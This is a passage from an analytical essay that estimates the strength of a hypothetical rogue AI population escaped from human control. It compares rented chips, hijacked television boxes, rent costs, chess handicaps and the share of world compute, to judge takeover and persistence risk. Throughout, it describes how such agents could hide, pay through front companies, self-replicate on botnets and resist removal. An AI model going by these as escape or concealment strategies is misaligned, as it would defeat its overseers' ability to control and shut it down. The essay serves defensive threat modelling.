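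Quality-adjusted labour is closer to what defenders care about than chips or tokens, but it is much harder to measure. Analysts would need to decide which tasks matter and test both sides' models on them under realistic conditions. They would also have to guess how well the copies worked together. Counting chips or tokens is useful partly because it avoids these judgements.

### What remains after rent and hiding

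Beckley's objection applies strongly to a population that has to pay for its own chips. If front companies, unreliable hosts and confiscated machines raise its costs from $2 to $3 per chip-hour, its 50,000 chips will cost $1.3 billion a year. The number of chips it can use for research, attack or growth depends on its income from paid work.

| Earnings per chip-hour | Chips needed to cover costs | Chips left over |
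|---|---|---|
| $3 | 50,000 | 0 |
| $4 | 37,500 | 12,500 |
| $6 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

At earnings of $3, the population has 0.31% of the world's operating compute but no net power. At $2.50, it can't cover its costs and has to shrink. Raising earnings by 50%, from $4 to $6, doubles the number of spare chips. Near the break-even point, small changes in earnings or in the cost of hiding greatly change how dangerous the population is, even though its gross size stays the same.

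This gives defenders a way to weaken a population they can't find. If stricter identity checks raised its costs from $3 to $3.50 while it earned $4, its spare chips would halve from 12,500 to 6,250. A count of its copies or H100-equivalents would show no improvement until the population began to shrink.

A rogue population running on stolen machines pays no rent, but it has to keep finding new machines as owners clean up or replace the old ones. Agents hidden inside a developer's own data centres would have more compute left over from the same number of H100-equivalents, because the developer would pay for the chips and repairs.

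Most of the world's AI chips are busy with other work, such as answering customers' questions or choosing which posts to show people, so it would be wrong to subtract the population's expenses while counting all the defenders' chips as free. But the defenders could interrupt some of that work. A government could order a company to stop recommending videos for a month and use the chips for defence, whereas the population would lose its computers if it stopped paying rent for a month. The defenders' net power should therefore include chips whose work could be interrupted in an emergency, but not those that hospitals, power companies and other essential services need.

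### Ten million television boxes

The television boxes in Anthropic's October 2026 study are a useful test of these units. Suppose a population hijacked ten million of them, about five times the peak size of Kimwolf, a real botnet of more than two million devices. At 15 boxes per copy, the population could run about 667,000 copies, which together would produce 260,000 tokens a second.

The hijacked devices would together match the output of 200 H100 data-centre chips, at 1,300 tokens a second per chip. Renting those chips would cost $3.5 million a year, or 35 cents for each hijacked device. The population would have about 0.001% of the world's operating AI compute.

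| Unit | 50,000 H100-equivalents | Ten million boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 130,000 | 667,000 |
| Tokens a second | 6.5 million, from a larger model | 260,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 50,000 | about 200 |
| Share of operating AI compute | 0.31% | 0.001% |
| Rental price of the compute | $876 million a year | $3.5 million a year |

The population on the boxes has five times as many copies as the one in data centres, but only 1/250 of the compute. The estimate for the boxes is also on the high side, because Anthropic's boxes shared a fast local network, as Tom's Hardware points out, whereas boxes in different homes would have to wait for one another over ordinary internet connections. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* therefore treats the figure of 40 H100s for a Kimwolf-sized network as a maximum.

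Adding up tokens also hides how slow each copy is. At 0.39 tokens a second, one copy takes 71 hours to produce the 100,000 tokens that stand for an hour of skilled work in the earlier conversion. If each step depended on the one before, a task that would take a person 40 hours would take the copy about four months, and the other 666,999 copies couldn't speed it up. A data-centre copy running at 50 tokens a second would finish the same task in less than a day.

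Replacing lost copies would take up much of the little work that the boxes could do, because setting up each new copy takes roughly 3 to 6 days of another copy's time. Multiplying this number of days by the fraction of devices lost each day gives the share of the population's time spent on replacements. That share would be 27% to 56% at Mirai's ordinary loss rate of about 9% a day, and between half and slightly more than all of the population's time at the 17% a day that followed from the quarantine La Nouvelle Tribune mentions.

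That calculation leaves out finding and breaking into new devices, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be much lower if the agents wrote an ordinary program for the routine steps and used the AI model only when something unexpected happened. The agents would then be easier to keep running, though the boxes would still produce very few tokens.

Still, a population like this could be extremely hard to remove, even if it took days to double, as Zhou and Freeman expect in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). Defenders would have to persuade or force millions of households to clean or discard cheap devices. If they missed 1% of ten million devices, 100,000 would remain, enough to run about 6,700 copies.

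H100-equivalents undervalue the boxes in one respect. According to Centrum.cz, the security journalist Brian Krebs has described how criminals already use millions of similar devices as relays to hide where internet traffic comes from. Ten million home internet addresses might be very useful to a better-equipped AI population for disguising its activity. That value depends on the number and location of the devices, and hardly at all on their processing power.

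### Who can switch the machines off

A population can use compute without controlling it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Some agents consist of little more than a few text files, perhaps 50 kilobytes, of instructions for a commercial AI service. Such agents would own no chips or weights, so counting stolen hardware would put their power at zero. Counting the compute they used would be more informative, but the service could cut them off by closing their accounts.

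At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If the hypothetical population rented its 50,000 H100-equivalents from owners in the same proportions, about 35,500 would be in those five companies' data centres. If the companies identified and closed the population's accounts, it would have 14,500 left. A population that had hidden 20,000 H100-equivalents in its own buildings would then have more compute than the one that had rented 50,000.

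Legal control matters for similar reasons. A front company can sign leases, employ people and hold a bank account, but a court can freeze the account once investigators link it to the agents. The population also can't openly sue anyone who cheats it. Assets held through a front company are therefore worth less than the same assets held by a lawful company, and they could lose nearly all their value in a day.

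For some purposes, physical assets matter far more than other assets of the same price. A laboratory that can culture a virus might cost less than a large technology company's hourly revenue. Factories, power stations and weapons also can't be sensibly measured in H100s.

Separate figures for an AI population's compute, money and physical access, with a note on how easily it could turn one into another, would be more useful than a single score. An index like the one for countries would average the population's share of each. A population with 0.3% of compute, a negligible share of wealth and no physical assets would score about 0.1% if the three were weighted equally. Averaging assumes that more of one component makes up for less of another, but doubling the compute doesn't replace a laboratory if an attack needs both a design and a laboratory.

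### How far skill can replace resources

Resources and skill are partly interchangeable, and chess offers some evidence of how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. In 2023, an amateur player wrote about playing Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, with Stockfish starting without some of its pieces. The player found that a large enough handicap let an ordinary player win, and concluded that the victory of "brain over brawn" is not obvious and that a rogue AI might face a far greater imbalance, with armies against it and only human-run servers to run on.

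Stronger players need a smaller handicap to beat a chess program. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in games that Komodo began without a knight. But the handicap needed has grown since then. The developers of Leela Chess Zero trained versions of their program to start with pieces missing, and the one without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games. Ordinary programs assume that the opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to choose moves from a losing position. A program that has learned to set traps for fallible opponents does better with the same pieces. Evidence from one program can therefore understate what a better-adapted one could do with the same handicap.

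Chess players conventionally value a queen at nine pawns, a rook at five, and a bishop or knight at three. Each side starts with material worth 39 pawns, not counting the king. These values make it possible to compare the handicaps with shares of power.

| Program's pieces | Program's share of material |
|---|---|
| All except a knight | 48% |
| All except the queen | 43% |
| King and three pawns | 7% |

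In chess material, a share of 0.31% would be about an eighth of a pawn. Games with a handicap of a knight or a queen are therefore contests between nearly equal forces, and are very weak evidence about a population outnumbered more than 300 to one. Under the Lanchester laws described earlier, each of its fighters would need to be about 320 times as good as a defender if they fought one-on-one, or about 100,000 times as good if every fighter could aim at every opponent.

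In some ways, the chess comparison understates the weaker side's disadvantage. Chess players take turns, so a program with three pawns still makes as many moves as its opponent, whereas a defender with 300 times as many agents can do many things at once. Chess rules also don't let a player cut off the power to the opponent's computer, as a defender might do to rogue AIs.

In other ways, the chess analogy makes the defenders' position look too strong. Both chess players see the whole board and know that the game has started, but a rogue population can hide and choose when to act. It might persuade some of those opposing it to change sides, or use an AI that discovers strategies nobody knew were possible. It can also gain resources over time by earning money, stealing chips or making a research breakthrough. Chess has no equivalent, so we can't use it to predict whether a small population will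 stay small.

One reader of the 2023 experiment made a different objection, that stopping weak AIs thousands of times wouldn't help if a single AI later reached the combination of skill and resources it needed to win. The reader thought it would still be valuable to find the real-world equivalent of a king and three pawns, a level at which defenders almost always win, and to keep AIs below it. But developers would have a strong incentive to exceed that level, because more capable and better-resourced AIs are more useful. If the objection is right, defenders should track the strongest population that might exist, because the average strength of those they have already caught would tend to understate the danger.

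### What to compare the population with

The choice of denominator can change the share far more than any uncertainty about the number of chips. The table gives the 50,000 H100-equivalents as a share of several totals. For the world economy, it uses the $876 million a year that renting the chips would cost.

| Comparison | Size of the total | Population's share |
|---|---|---|
| World economic output | a little over $100 trillion a year | about 0.0008% |
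| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents | 0.25% |
| AI chips in operation | 16 million | 0.31% |
| Population plus OpenAI | 1.75 million | 2.9% |
| Population plus the compute used for defence, if that is 1% of operating chips | 210,000 | 24% |

World output is the right comparison for a long struggle in which governments could redirect the whole economy, as they did in the world wars. It is a poor comparison for the first week of an attack, because most of the economy consists of farms, shops, houses and other things that are no use against hostile software. Compute already assigned to defence is much more relevant then, but nobody knows how much there is, and the 1% in the table is only an illustration.

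The two sides of the comparison should also cover the same kind of activity. Comparing all 50,000 of the population's chips with only the defenders' security systems would be unfair, because most of the population's chips might be earning rent. If it can spare 12,500, its share of the combined total falls from 24% to about 7%. If the defenders then raise their effort from 1% of operating chips to 10%, it falls to 0.8%. The 0.8% figure is the better guide to the danger if the defenders can do this in hours, and the 7% figure is better if they need months.

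A rogue population's compute can grow relative to one denominator while shrinking relative to another. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If a rogue population's compute grew 3.5-fold in a year, its share of world compute would rise by about 17%, while its compute relative to OpenAI's would fall by an eighth. Defenders who relied on AI at every hospital and bank would have reason to worry about the rising world share, while those who relied on one leading laboratory might take comfort from the fall relative to OpenAI.

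The pattern could continue for some time, because the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, keep growing a third faster than the world, and reach about 80% within five years. Most of the defenders' AI power would then depend on whether two companies were willing and able to use it, and on how well they protected it.

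### Matching the unit to the outcome

For a population that can't be removed, the number of independent places where it runs is more informative than its share of compute. An assessment should compare how fast the population gains such places with how fast defenders close them, and count the owners who would have to cooperate to shut down the rest. By this measure, the ten million boxes are more worrying than 50,000 chips rented from five companies. EleutherAI's measure, the uncooperative share of AI labour, wouldn't show this, because the boxes do almost no work.

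Mass casualties depend mostly on whether the agents can complete one task, designing a pathogen. Suppose this takes ten years of full-time expert work, or 20,000 hours. At 100,000 tokens an hour, that is two billion tokens. The population in data centres would produce that many in about five minutes and the one on the boxes in about two hours, though steps that have to happen in order would take far longer. Doubling either population's share of world compute would therefore make little difference. The model on the boxes isn't good enough for the task. The useful measures are the best available model's chance of success at the task and whether the agents can get into a laboratory or recruit someone who can.

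Shares of power are most useful for assessing the risk of takeover. The closest single unit is quality-adjusted labour, minus the labour needed for survival, compared with what defenders could use in the same period. H100-equivalents are a reasonable substitute when both sides have similar models and similar costs. They become misleading if the population has a much better model, as Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be, or if it must use nearly all its chips to earn the rent.

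Physical control needs a separate measure. To gain lasting control of the world, a rogue AI population has to acquire power stations, factories and ways to use force, or win over the people who run them. These purchases and recruits would probably be easier to see than hidden copies, and a rising share of such assets and people under the population's control would be a better sign of an approaching takeover than a rising number of tokens.
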